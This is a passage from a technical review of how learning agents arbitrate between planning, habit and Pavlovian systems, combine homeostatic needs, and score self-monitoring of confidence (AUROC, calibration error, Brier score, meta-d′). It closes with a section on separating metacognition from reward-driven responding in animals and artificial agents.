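Shan and colleagues expect the arbitrator to adapt quickly because it recalculates the weight at every step, but the published rule only adds to the counts. After 1,000 predictions, 900 of them accurate, 50 errors in a row would lower the share of accurate predictions only from 90 to about 86 percent. Unless the designers reset the counts or gave less weight to old ones, an experienced agent would be slow to detect that its map was out of date.

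The counts may also not be comparable, because the two systems' errors are on different scales. The planning system's error is a distance in the grid, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The habit system's error is in units of reward, and reaching the goal brings a reward of 100. The habit system can look unreliable just because its errors are larger numbers. The planning system can also predict the next cell perfectly and still plan a poor route.

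Shan and colleagues trained their agents for 1,200 episodes of up to 800 steps and averaged the results over 40 simulated runs. The full agent, with all three kinds of learning, settled fastest, after around 200 episodes. Guidi and colleagues found the same order in 60 runs of 2,400 episodes. The full agent learned fastest, and the purely instrumental habit learner learned more slowly than the version with Pavlovian reactions. Both papers present these comparisons mainly as learning curves.

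The weight on planning rose during training but settled at a lower level in the full agent than in one without Pavlovian reactions. Shan and colleagues attribute this difference to safer exploration. In their account, the Pavlovian bias keeps the agent out of areas without GPS, so the habit system encounters fewer surprises and becomes more reliable. If so, the Pavlovian bias changes how much the habit system should be trusted, and the arbitrator's counts reflect the improvement without a separate signal.

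These results do not show how much the arbitrator contributes. The comparisons remove planning or Pavlovian reactions, but none keeps planning at a constant weight. A planner with a fixed weight of 0.5 might do just as well. The benefit of the Pavlovian part is also hard to interpret in Shan and colleagues' experiment, because they assume the agent has already learned what the cues mean and specify in advance which cells attract and which repel. The full agent therefore starts with useful information about the grid that the other agents can't use in the same way.

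The Pavlovian bias has a fixed weight of 1 in these experiments, so the agent monitors the reliability of its habits and plans but not of its reactions to cues. Mahajan (2025), in *Safe Learning in Humans and Machines*, argues for a variable weight here too. A constant tendency to withdraw from danger keeps a learner safe but stops it from finding out when a threatening route is worth taking. The thesis proposes that this tendency should be stronger when outcomes are harder to predict. In grid-world simulations, an agent with a flexible weight adapted better than one with a fixed weight after the reward moved to a new place. The work on radio beacons lacks this type of comparison. Mahajan also ran a basic test of the idea with people, using a virtual-reality task in which they could approach or withdraw.

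### Needs combined into one reward

Shan and colleagues' agents also have limited battery and mission time. At every step, they compute a motivational signal by adding 0.4 times the fraction of the battery used to 0.4 times the fraction of the time passed. They multiply this signal by 0.6 and subtract the result from the reward. An agent that has used half of its battery and half of its time therefore loses 0.24 from its reward at that step. Agents with this signal learned faster than those without it.

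This is an example of scalarisation, combining several goals or needs into one number to maximise. It works here as pressure to finish quickly, but it would not be enough for the foraging robot. The agents store one value for each move from each position, whatever the battery level, so they can't learn to stop at a charger only when the battery is low.

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, developed a more general form of scalarisation to explain how animals learn to look after their bodies. Homeostasis is the regulation of internal variables, such as temperature or blood sugar, around set values. Their agent's state includes these variables as well as the world outside. They define its overall drive as its distance from all the set values together:

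D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here h₁ is the present level of the first variable and h₁* is its set value. The exponents n and m determine how strongly large deficits count. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose n = 4, m = 2, and the robot is 4 units short of charge and 1 unit short of cooling. The drive is the square root of 4⁴ + 1⁴, or √257, which is about 16.03. Gaining one unit of charge reduces it to √82, or about 9.06, for a reward of about 6.98. Gaining one unit of cooling reduces it to √256, or 16, for a reward of about 0.03. The reward for one unit is over 200 times as large for the larger need. With both exponents at 1, the two rewards would be equal.

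The reward for cooling is small partly because the battery is low. If the robot had plenty of charge, the same unit of cooling would bring a reward of 1. Keramati and Gutkin intended this, because a strong need can make an animal less interested in satisfying an unrelated one. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, report that later experiments have found such competition between needs in behaviour. The formula therefore settles conflicts before the agent has learned anything, by making one outcome more rewarding than the other. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then train the agent to maximise this single reward.

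Keramati and Gutkin proved that maximising this reward over time is equivalent to minimising the drive over time, provided that the agent discounts future rewards, counting them for less than immediate ones. Without discounting, rises and falls in drive cancel out. Suppose one policy takes the drive from 16 straight to 0, where it stays, while another takes it from 16 up to 25 and then down to 0. The rewards are 16 and 0 under the first policy, and −9 and 25 under the second. Both add up to 16, even though the robot comes closer to breaking down under the second. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, the totals become 16 and 13.5, so the safer policy has the higher total.

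An agent trained in this way can also act before a need arises. Keramati and Gutkin cite an experiment in which animals received alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. Over eight days, the alcohol lowered their temperature less and less. When the cue came without alcohol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal, so they had apparently learned to warm up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin gave simulated agents a choice between warming up and doing nothing when the cue appeared. The agents gradually learned to warm up, because the combined effect of warming and alcohol left them closer to the set temperature.

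Later work has extended homeostatic rewards to deep reinforcement learning, in which large neural networks learn the policy. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies them to eating habits. Yoshida and colleagues describe simulated agents that learned whole-body movement because they had to reach food. They also point out that exploration is harder for an agent with several needs than for one with a single goal, because after finding water it must keep returning to drink while still looking for food.

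The combined reward depends on how the designer measures charge and temperature, which the theory doesn't specify. The two have no natural common unit, so the choice of scale sets the robot's priorities. With exponents of 4 and 2, recording temperature in tenths of a degree instead of whole degrees multiplies its effect on the drive by 100 when it is the only deficit. The robot may then prioritize cooling over everything else because of an arbitrary choice of unit.

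### One learner for each need

An agent can instead keep its needs separate until it chooses an action. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compares a single learner with an agent made of several learners, one for each need. Each learner receives a reward for relieving its own need and estimates the value of every available action. The agent adds up these estimates for each action and normally takes the action with the highest total.

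Both agents moved around a small grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. Each agent had four internal levels to maintain, which started at 0.5 and had a target of 5. Moving to a cell raised each level according to the resources there, while all four levels fell by 0.004 per step. The agents could see only the nine cells around them and their own internal levels. They learned over one continuous run of 30,000 steps. Both designs had about 1.09 million trainable parameters, so the modular agent did not have the advantage of a larger network.

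Reinforcement learners usually need their designers to impose some exploration. Dulberg and colleagues made their agents move at random at first, then reduced the chance of a random move from 100 to 1 percent over anywhere from 1 to 10,000 steps. The single learner did better the longer it had to explore. The modular agent did well whatever the length of the reduction, and with a one-step reduction it matched or beat the best single learners.

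Dulberg and colleagues suggest that conflict between the learners makes the agent explore. When the learner for water has the most influence, it takes the agent to water, and the learner for food finds out about places it would not have chosen to visit. This hypothesis fits the results, but the experiment did not vary the amount of conflict while keeping everything else the same.

Halfway through the 30,000 steps, the researchers fixed one internal level at 20, which was far above its set value and outside anything the agents had experienced, and the agents could not change it. This disrupted the single learner's control of the other three needs, and that control did not clearly recover. The modular agent kept those three needs close to their set values.

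The reward formula may explain part of this difference. Both agents used exponents of 4 and 2, but the single learner combined all the needs under one root. A need fixed at 20 is 15 units from its set value. If that need stays in the formula, reducing another need's deficit from 4 to 3 changes the drive from √(15⁴ + 4⁴) to √(15⁴ + 3⁴), a reward of only about 0.39. In the modular agent, the learner for the second need would still receive 4² − 3², or 7. The single learner therefore had much weaker rewards to learn from, as well as an unfamiliar situation.

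The experiment therefore changed both the number of learners and the way their rewards combine. A single learner that received the plain sum of the four separate rewards would also have earned 7 for that improvement. Comparing that learner with the modular agent would have better tested whether modularity itself makes an agent robust.

Summing separate values can also mislead the modular agent, because each learner estimates future reward as though it will choose all the later actions. Suppose a one-way path leads to a fork, with a charger worth 10 to one learner on the left and shade worth 10 to another on the right. Both learners value the path at 10, for a total of 20, although the robot can take only one branch and collect 10. Another path leads to a shaded charger worth 6 to each learner, and the robot would collect the full 12. The robot still chooses the path to the fork because its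 total is higher. In Dulberg and colleagues' grid, the agents could always go back for another resource, so this kind of mistake would have lost them less reward.

The 2022 paper was an early demonstration in a toy environment. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023) followed it with simulations in a wider range of environments. Compared with single learners, modular agents again explored without outside prompting and adapted better to changes in their environment. They also kept their needs met more successfully as the number of competing needs increased. Further analysis suggested that the modular architecture let agents explore more and represent their surroundings more efficiently.

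### Settling a conflict without registering it

The homeostatic reward and the summed values do not require monitoring. Both work without any signal about the agent's own processing, as does a fixed rule based on the thermometer and the battery gauge.

Adding up the values discards the evidence of conflict. Suppose the robot's heat learner gives stopping a value of 6 and driving a value of 2, while its charge learner gives them 1 and 4. The totals are 7 and 6, so the robot stops. If both learners had instead valued stopping at 3.5 and driving at 3, they would have agreed, but the totals would be the same and the robot would still stop. To distinguish conflict from agreement, the robot would need a monitor like Botvinick and colleagues' that compares the learners' values before the robot adds them.

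A reliability signal could also change the outcome. If the heat learner's predictions had recently been poor, the arbitrator might halve its weight. Stopping would then be worth 4 and driving 5, so the robot would drive. Dulberg and colleagues proposed a more flexible method than a plain sum, in which another reinforcement learner adjusts the weight of each need as conditions change. Such an arbitrator could use the other learners' prediction errors, but it might equally learn from the battery gauge and the thermometer alone which weights tend to bring the most reward.

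## How is the accuracy of self-monitoring scored?

A reliability signal can improve arbitration only if it is accurate. To score the signal, an experimenter needs to know whether each decision was correct and how confident the agent was. The experimenter can usually check correctness against an answer key. Confidence is harder to measure, and the choice of method affects the score.

### Ratings

The most direct method is to collect a confidence rating after each decision, on a scale such as 1 to 5 or as a probability. An agent with a confidence output, like Phua's, produces this rating automatically. With a language model, researchers can ask for a rating in words or calculate one from the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens of its answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model can do well on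 one of these two measures and badly on the other, so researchers should state which they used.

Ratings in words tend to bunch together. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, cites a finding that more than 78 percent of ratings on a scale of 0 to 100 fell on three round numbers. The wording of the request may matter too. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) describes a check in which researchers kept 99 questions and a model's answers fixed, then asked once for the probability that each answer was right and once for the probability that it was wrong. The two should add up to 100 percent, and any discrepancy comes from how the model was asked, because the answer is the same.

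Small reinforcement-learning agents often cannot give confidence ratings. *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning* (2026) instead used the output of the agent's critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, just before the agent touched one of two targets. These estimates followed the same pattern as human confidence ratings. The method works best when every correct choice earns the same reward, because otherwise a high estimate could reflect a large reward rather than a likely one.

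### Opting out and betting

An experimenter can also infer confidence from an agent's choices. In an opt-out task, the agent may decline to answer, which leaves the experimenter with no answer to score on the questions where confidence was low. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) avoids this problem by having language models answer every question in one phase and letting them abstain only in a later phase.

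In post-decision wagering, the method used with the blindsight patient G.Y., the agent answers first and then bets on its answer. Phua's payoff of +1 for a correct bet, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining shows where the betting threshold comes from. If the answer has probability p of being right, the bet is worth on average:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

The agent should bet when p exceeds 0.5, because the bet's expected value is then above zero. A bet is worth 0.2 on average at p = 0.6 and −0.2 at p = 0.4.

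The threshold changes with the payoffs. In *The ACUTE Protocol*, Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026) derive a general formula for cases where declining pays 0. The threshold is the loss from a wrong bet divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from a correct one. With a loss of 3 and a gain of 1, the agent should bet only when its confidence is above 0.75.

The even payoff is a poor test of self-monitoring in a two-choice task. An agent that picks the answer it considers more likely always has a confidence of at least 0.5, so it should almost never decline the bet, however good its monitoring is. A larger penalty for wrong bets makes declining the better choice when confidence is low.

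Total winnings can also mislead. An agent that gets 80 of 100 answers right and always bets wins 60. With a perfect monitor, it would decline to bet on the 20 wrong answers and win 80. But an agent that gets 90 right and always bets also wins 80, without any monitoring. The useful figure is how much more an agent wins than it would have by betting every time.

Loss aversion also affects people's bets, as Schurger and Sher suspected in G.Y.'s case. Fleming and Dolan (2010), in *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*, had 13 participants judge whether a briefly displayed string of letters was a word, then bet either 50p or a larger sum, from £1 to £10. As the larger sum rose, participants chose it less often after correct answers, although they were just as good at recognising words. In the model that best fitted their bets, losses counted on average 2.74 times as much as gains.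 On its own, that weight would raise the threshold in the +1/−1 game from 0.5 to about 0.73. In the experiments in *‘Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is!’*, people also bet more after a run of losses, but their confidence ratings were generally higher after wins.

A yes-or-no bet does not distinguish a confidence of 0.55 from one of 0.95. Letting the agent choose how much to stake recovers some of this information. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) reports a pilot in which language models bet fictional coins. They were right about 99 percent of the time when they staked 40,000 coins or more, and much less often when they staked very little. However, if an agent learns from the payoffs, betting trains the behaviour it is meant to test.

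### Type-2 AUROC

Once every decision has a confidence value, the experimenter can measure metacognitive sensitivity, usually with the type-2 AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct decision had higher confidence than a randomly chosen error. It is called "type 2" because it scores the agent's judgements about its own decisions rather than its judgements about the world, which are type 1.

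Suppose an agent gives three correct answers with confidence 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong answers with confidence 0.7 and 0.3. Pairing each correct answer with each wrong one gives six pairs. The correct answers at 0.9 and 0.8 have higher confidence than both wrong answers, while the one at 0.6 has higher confidence than only the wrong answer at 0.3. The correct answer therefore has the higher confidence in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie would count as half a pair.

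The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic", which is a curve. Fleming and Lau describe drawing it by treating every answer above some threshold as high-confidence, then plotting the share of correct answers above the threshold against the share of errors above it. At a threshold of 0.75, two of the three correct answers count as high-confidence and neither error does. At 0.65, one error does too. Lowering the threshold step by step traces the whole curve, and the area under it is again 5/6.

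A high-or-low bet supplies only one threshold, but that is enough for a rough estimate of the area under the curve. The estimate is the share of correct answers that received a high bet, minus the share of errors that did, plus 1, all divided by 2. For Pasquali and colleagues' wagering networks, the area was about 0.70 without noise and 0.64 with it. The estimate is rough because it can change with an agent's willingness to bet high, even when the curve stays the same.

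AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, give the example of someone who reports 100 percent confidence in every correct answer and 99 percent in every error. The AUROC is a perfect 1, but anyone who believed the 99 percent figure would be misled, because every answer given with that confidence is wrong.

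If an agent makes no errors, there are no pairs of correct and incorrect answers to compare, so the AUROC is undefined. If it makes only one error, the score is the share of correct answers ranked above that error, so it depends entirely on where that one error ranks. Scoring a very capable agent's monitoring this way therefore requires harder questions.

Mixing easy and hard items can inflate the score. Suppose the foraging robot labels 100 sharp images with 90 percent accuracy and 100 blurred ones with 60 percent accuracy. It reports a confidence of 0.9 for every sharp image and 0.6 for every blurred one. Within each set all the ratings are tied, so the AUROC is 0.5, but across all 200 images it is 0.70. The score is higher because the robot rated sharp images above blurred ones, which it could do without any information about its own processing.

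### Calibration error

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. To calculate the expected calibration error, an experimenter sorts the answers into bins by confidence, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

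An agent that always reports a confidence of 0.8 and is right 80 percent of the time has a calibration error of zero, because all its answers fall into one bin where confidence and accuracy are both 0.8. But its confidence doesn't help identify its mistakes, because it is the same for correct answers and errors, which gives an AUROC of 0.5.

The choice of bins can change the calibration error. Fleming and Lau describe a person who gets 60 percent of questions right, with a confidence of 0.9 in each correct answer and 0.8 in each wrong one. With a separate bin for each rating, the gaps are 0.1 and 0.8, and the calibration error is 0.38. If one wide bin holds both ratings, average confidence is 0.86 against an accuracy of 0.6, and the calibration error drops to 0.26. Very narrow bins can contain a single answer, and a bin with one answer rated 0.8 has a gap of either 0.2 or 0.8, even if the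 agent is perfectly calibrated. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found in simulations that the best number of bins grows with the number of answers.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error, so it doesn't need bins. Lower scores are better, and an agent gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability of being right. The table compares three monitors attached to agents that each get 80 of 100 answers right. Each agent bets when its confidence is above 0.5, with the +1/−1 payoff.

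| Confidence reported | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for every answer | 0 | 0.16 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 if right, 0.6 if wrong | 0.20 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 1 if right, 0 if wrong | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |

The monitor that reports 0.9 for right answers and 0.6 for wrong ones separates them perfectly, but its agent earns no more than the agent whose monitor always reports the same confidence, because 0.6 is still high enough to bet on. An engineer could fix this by converting every 0.9 to 1 and every 0.6 to 0. No conversion can fix the constant monitor, because it gives the same number for right and wrong answers. Poor calibration is therefore often easier to fix than poor sensitivity.

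The Brier score also has a drawback, because it mixes monitoring with task performance. An agent that always reports 0.95 and is right 95 percent of the time scores 0.0475. In a hypothetical example from Subramani and colleagues, task accuracy is 50 percent, and the monitor reports 0.75 for every correct answer and 0.25 for every error. This monitor identifies every mistake but gets a worse score of 0.0625.

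### Correcting for task difficulty

AUROC also tends to rise when the task gets easier, even if the monitor is no better. Signal-detection theory, which psychologists use to separate sensitivity from bias, explains why. It represents the evidence on each trial as one number. Suppose chargers usually give the robot's vision network high values and crates low ones, with each set of values forming a bell curve of the same width. The robot answers "charger" when the value is above a cut-off. Its sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations:

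d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of chargers that the robot labels "charger", and the false-alarm rate is the share of crates that it labels "charger". The function z converts a proportion to a position on a standard bell curve. If the rates are 84 and 16 percent, the z values are about 1 and −1, so d′, the difference between them, is about 2.

The same evidence can provide the robot's confidence, since values far from the cut-off are more likely to lead to a correct label. When the two curves are far apart, most correct labels come from values well away from the cut-off and errors cluster near it, so confidence separates correct labels from errors more easily. For an unbiased robot with a perfect monitor, one that makes ideal use of the evidence, the AUROC is about 0.66 when d′ is 1 and 0.80 when d′ is 2.

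Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau developed meta-d′, which is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the agent's confidence ratings. A fitting program searches for this value. If the agent's d′ is 2 but its ratings look like those of an ideal observer with a d′ of 1.4, its meta-d′ is 1.4. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives the M-ratio, here 0.7. Fleming and Lau call this ratio metacognitive efficiency, and interpret 0.7 as a loss of 30 percent of the available evidence between the decision and the confidence judgement.

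Dividing meta-d′ by d′, which gives the M-ratio, mostly corrects for task difficulty in people. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 measures on large sets of human data. AUROC and meta-d′ both rose strongly as tasks became easier, while the M-ratio fell slightly, a small overcorrection. Subtracting d′ from meta-d′ overcorrected more.

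The choice of measure can reverse a comparison between models. Servajean and Servajean gave three language models two-choice tasks, with at least 10,000 trials for each estimate. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had a higher AUROC when judging whether a sentence was positive or negative than Mistral-Medium-2508 had when distinguishing speech from writing, but Mistral had the higher M-ratio. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever the reason, so it suits an operator deciding which answers to check. A researcher studying the monitor itself needs the M-ratio, which measures how much of the available evidence the monitor uses.

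### Assumptions that may fail for artificial agents

Meta-d′ was designed for choices between two alternatives, but many artificial agents perform other kinds of tasks. Cacioli explains that when a model answers open-ended questions, there are not two types of stimulus from which to calculate d′, so researchers may substitute correct and incorrect answers. They then calculate d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of confidence and correctness, which forces the M-ratio (meta-d′ divided by d′) close to 1. Cacioli used the M-ratio in an earlier version of the paper and withdrew it for this reason.

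His replacement is the fraction by which knowing the confidence in an answer reduces uncertainty about whether the answer is correct. For the robot that gave high confidence to 60 of its 70 correct labels and 6 of its 30 errors, this is about a third. The measure doesn't require bell curves or a two-way choice. It adjusts for the overall share of correct answers but, unlike the M-ratio, does not compare the monitor with an ideal observer.

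Even in two-choice tasks, people and neural networks may make errors for different reasons. Fleming and Lau assume roughly constant difficulty, so that a person's accuracy and confidence vary because of noise inside the person. A neural network that runs without randomness always gives the same answer to the same image, so its errors reflect differences between images, which may not produce two bell curves of equal width. Adding controlled noise to the input, as Phua did, comes closer to the conditions the theory assumes.

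The monitor may also have information that the decision did not use. If the robot takes a second picture before it rates its confidence, its M-ratio could rise above 1 even if it monitors the original decision no better than before. Rahnev warns against automatically reading a ratio above 1 as a gain in information or one below 1 as a loss, because mixing levels of difficulty can also change the ratio.

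The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ becomes unstable when performance is very poor. If d′ is 0.1, an error of 0.1 in estimating meta-d′ changes the ratio by 1, but at a d′ of 2 the same error changes it by only 0.05. Rahnev recommends a d′ above 1, or roughly 69 percent accuracy, and excluded people who were right more than 95 percent of the time. A hit rate of exactly 100 percent has an infinite z-score. Researchers often avoid this by adding 0.5 to every count, as in *Knowing that you know that you know?*, but this does not make up for the lack of actual errors.

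### Which scores to report together

An evaluation should report first-order accuracy and the number of errors alongside AUROC and calibration error. *CALIBER* (2026), a study of confidence before and after reasoning, reports AUROC with both calibration error and the Brier score, because a monitor can be calibrated on average and still fail to distinguish successes from failures. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found the opposite problem in language models whose confidence separated right from wrong answers well but had high calibration error. For two-choice tasks with moderate accuracy, the M-ratio is worth adding, especially when comparing agents that differ in skill. If items vary in difficulty, the evaluation should also report the scores separately for each difficulty level.

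When a monitor will control an action, the evaluation should report the payoff at realistic stakes and compare it with the payoff from always acting. If the stakes are unknown, Subramani and colleagues' utility score can be used, which averages over all possible thresholds and gives a perfect monitor 1. On a task with 50 percent accuracy, a monitor that always gives the same output can still score 0.75, so that baseline should be reported with the score.

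All of these measures are more reliable with more trials. In Rahnev's human data, scores from two halves of the same person's trials had an average correlation of 0.42 when he calculated each measure from 50 trials, and 0.86 with 100. Artificial agents can usually complete thousands of trials. Repeating some questions in different words is also useful, because AUROC, calibration error and the Brier score do not measure whether confidence stays stable under rewording, as *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) points out.

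The labels that mark each answer right or wrong also need checking. Cacioli found that his automatic scorer had marked as wrong 53 percent of one model's correct answers and 26 percent of another's, mainly because it failed to recognise a correct answer inside a longer sentence. After he corrected the labels, the model whose confidence had seemed most informative dropped to third of four. His earlier finding that less accurate models had more informative confidence weakened on one set of questions and disappeared on the other.

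Few developers publish even the basic scores. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at public reports for nine recent language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All nine reports included results on dozens of benchmarks, but none included calibration. Most of those benchmarks already have answer keys, so developers would only need to record a confidence value for each answer to measure it.

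## How can self-monitoring be told apart from learning which response pays?

An agent can signal its confidence accurately without monitoring itself. Suppose the foraging robot can label a photograph "charger" or "crate", or pass and leave the label to a human operator. A correct label earns 1 point, a wrong label loses 3, and a pass earns 0. The robot makes most of its errors on blurred photographs, so training teaches it to pass on them. Although it now appears to know when it is likely to be wrong, it may only have learned that passing on blurred photographs earns more points than labelling them, which would be reward following.

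Psychologists have argued over the same problem in animals since the 1990s. An animal that avoids hard tests may be uncertain, or it may have learned which tests tend to go unrewarded.

### Animals that decline a test

In 1995, J. David Smith and colleagues published the first report of apparent metacognition in an animal, a bottlenose dolphin. *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (Hampton, 2009) describes the experiment. The dolphin pressed one paddle for a tone of 2,100 hertz and another for any lower tone, down to 1,200 hertz. Its accuracy fell as the lower tones approached 2,100 hertz. The researchers then added a third paddle, which replaced the current trial with an easy one. The dolphin seldom pressed it after low tones, but pressed it more often as the tones approached 2,100 hertz.

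Experiments with monkeys followed. *Formal models in animal-metacognition research* (Smith, Zakrzewski and Church, 2015) presents data from a macaque called Murph, who judged whether a box on a screen contained few or many lit pixels. The box had 60 levels of density. "Sparse" was the correct response for the lower 30 and "dense" for the upper 30. A correct response brought food, and an error brought a timeout. A third response let Murph move on to the next trial without food, a timeout or feedback. Over about 3,000 trials, he used this response most around the boundary between levels 30 and 31, where errors were most likely. People often produce the same pattern, and they say they decline because they feel unsure.

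Many earlier experiments had rewarded animals for declining, so the animals might have declined just to get the reward. Murph's third response earned nothing, which removes that explanation. It still let him escape trials that often ended in a timeout, so he had a reason to learn which densities to avoid.

### What the animal could be responding to

Hampton distinguishes private information, which only the individual has, from public information, which an onlooker could also use. If a colleague asks whether you remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, you have to search your memory. If a friend asks whether you could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology, you can judge from your training and from what six-year-olds tend to ask, and your friend could judge about as accurately as you.

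He then lists four kinds of information or process that could lead an animal to decline the right trials. One is environmental cues, which are features of the test, such as the frequency of the dolphin's tone. Difficulty varied with frequency in that experiment, so the dolphin could have learned to press the third paddle for a certain range of tones.

Behavioural cues come from what the animal itself does. Animals often hesitate or look back and forth when they have no ready response, and they could learn to decline whenever they hesitate. In one memory experiment that Hampton reviews, a monkey named Baker was asked whether a shape had been on a list. He often declined when it had not been, even though he was very accurate on those trials. Hampton suggests checking whether Baker was slow on them, because if he was, his slowness may have prompted him to decline.

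Response competition needs no cue. If "decline" is available at the same time as the other responses, it becomes more likely when they are weak. Suppose the robot picks each response with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its score, and "pass" always scores 2. For a clear photograph, "charger" scores 4 and "crate" scores 0, so the robot passes 12 percent of the time. For an unclear photograph, "charger" and "crate" both score 1, so it passes 58 percent of the time. The score for passing is the same in both cases, and no part of the robot has measured its uncertainty.

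The last possibility is introspection, in which the animal responds to the state of its own memory or to its own uncertainty. Hampton thinks researchers can infer introspection only by ruling out the other three. All four could explain the dolphin's behaviour.

Hampton's own 2001 experiment rules out more. Monkeys saw a picture and, after a delay, could be tested on choosing the matching one. On some trials, before the test appeared, they could accept it and earn a favourite reward if they answered correctly, or decline it and get a less desirable but guaranteed reward. On other trials they had to take the test. They were more accurate on tests they had accepted than on forced tests. They also declined more often after longer delays, and overwhelmingly declined when they had been shown no picture to remember.

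The monkeys chose whether to take the test before they saw it, so they could not have been reacting to their own hesitation over it, and declining did not compete with the test responses. New pictures every day made it hard to learn which ones to avoid. According to Crystal (2019), researchers came to regard this design as the gold standard. However, *Evolution of metamemory based on self-reference to own memory in artificial neural network with neuromodulation* reports the objection that a monkey might decline whenever the original picture looked complicated or hard to remember. That would explain the higher accuracy on accepted tests, but not how the monkeys behaved on trials without a picture. Hampton tentatively concludes that introspection is the most likely explanation.

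Results also differ between species. Hampton reports that pigeons have not reliably shown metacognition in such tests. In a simpler test, animals could look into opaque tubes for food before choosing one. Chimpanzees, orangutans and rhesus monkeys looked more often when they had not seen where the food was hidden, but the evidence from capuchin monkeys was less clear.

Behavioural cues are hard to classify as public or private. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty when choices are more difficult* (Allritz, McEwen and Call, 2021) reports that three chimpanzees wavered with their hands more often on harder choices. An onlooker can see the wavering, so Hampton would count it as public, but it arises from the chimpanzee's own difficulty in deciding. An agent that learned to pass when it had taken a long time to decide would be using a crude signal about its own processing.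 This counts as monitoring under the definition used here, even though an observer with a stopwatch could obtain the same signal.

### Two models that fit the same data

Some researchers have used mathematical models to argue that simple learning is enough to explain the animals' behaviour. Smith and colleagues fitted an illustrative model of this type to Murph's data. In the model, the responses "sparse" and "dense" become less attractive toward the middle of the scale, where they more often lead to errors. The third response, declining the trial, is equally attractive everywhere, and the simulated monkey chooses it wherever it is more attractive than the other two.

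They also fitted a metacognitive model, in which the monkey places one confidence limit on each side of the boundary and declines when its impression of the density falls between them. The best-fitting limits were 27.1 and 34.2. Each model had two adjustable numbers. The associative model's predicted response proportions differed from Murph's by an average of 0.019, and the metacognitive model's by 0.014.

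When Smith and colleagues fitted the metacognitive model to the associative model's predictions, the average difference was 0.0013. In both models, the monkey declines within a band around the middle of the scale. The band widens in the associative model when the third response, declining, becomes more attractive, and in the metacognitive model when the two limits move apart. Because both models describe the same behaviour, a good fit cannot show which account is right.

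By this argument, a successful associative model does not prove that an animal lacks self-monitoring, though it can show that a set of results does not require it. Crystal and Foote (2009), in *Metacognition in animals*, drew this second, weaker conclusion from the modelling work and called for new methods. In the same journal volume, Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009) replied in *Animal Metacognition* that associative mechanisms explain some of the important results poorly.

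### Delayed feedback and new tasks

Researchers can weaken the associative explanation by making it harder for animals to learn which response is rewarded. In *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals*, Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues (2010) gave humans and monkeys a series of qualitatively different tasks with an uncertainty response. They withheld feedback until the end of each block of trials and gave it in a rearranged order, so participants could not easily connect an outcome with a particular response. Both species still used the uncertainty response to decline the most difficult trials. Couchman and colleagues concluded that the monkeys could be monitoring their decisions, though not necessarily with full self-awareness.

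*Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?* (Le Pelley, 2012) then showed that a simple reinforcement-learning model could reproduce the key findings and several others that researchers had thought too difficult for associative models. The delayed feedback therefore did not rule out reinforcement learning.

Delaying feedback is also a weak control for artificial agents, because reinforcement-learning algorithms are designed to handle delayed rewards. Suppose the robot receives only a total score for each block of ten photographs. One total does not show which labels were wrong, but over thousands of blocks the totals will be lower when the robot labels many blurred photographs than when it passes on them, and training can use that difference.

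Smith and colleagues also argue that a general ability to detect uncertainty is the simpler explanation, because it would account for results from many tasks, while associative explanations need different cues for different experiments. They add that monkeys and humans have related brains, so similar behaviour probably has similar causes. This second argument does not apply to artificial agents, which share no ancestry with humans, but engineers have other ways to find out what an agent's responses depend on.

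### Controls for an artificial agent

The most basic control is a set of probe trials without reward, in which the experimenter stops training, withholds all feedback and checks whether the robot still passes on the same photographs. This rules out the possibility that the robot is learning during the test when to pass. Freezing the network's weights alone may not be enough, because an agent with a memory can still adapt within a test if it receives its rewards as input. Probe trials also don't remove anything the robot learned earlier, including a rule about blur.

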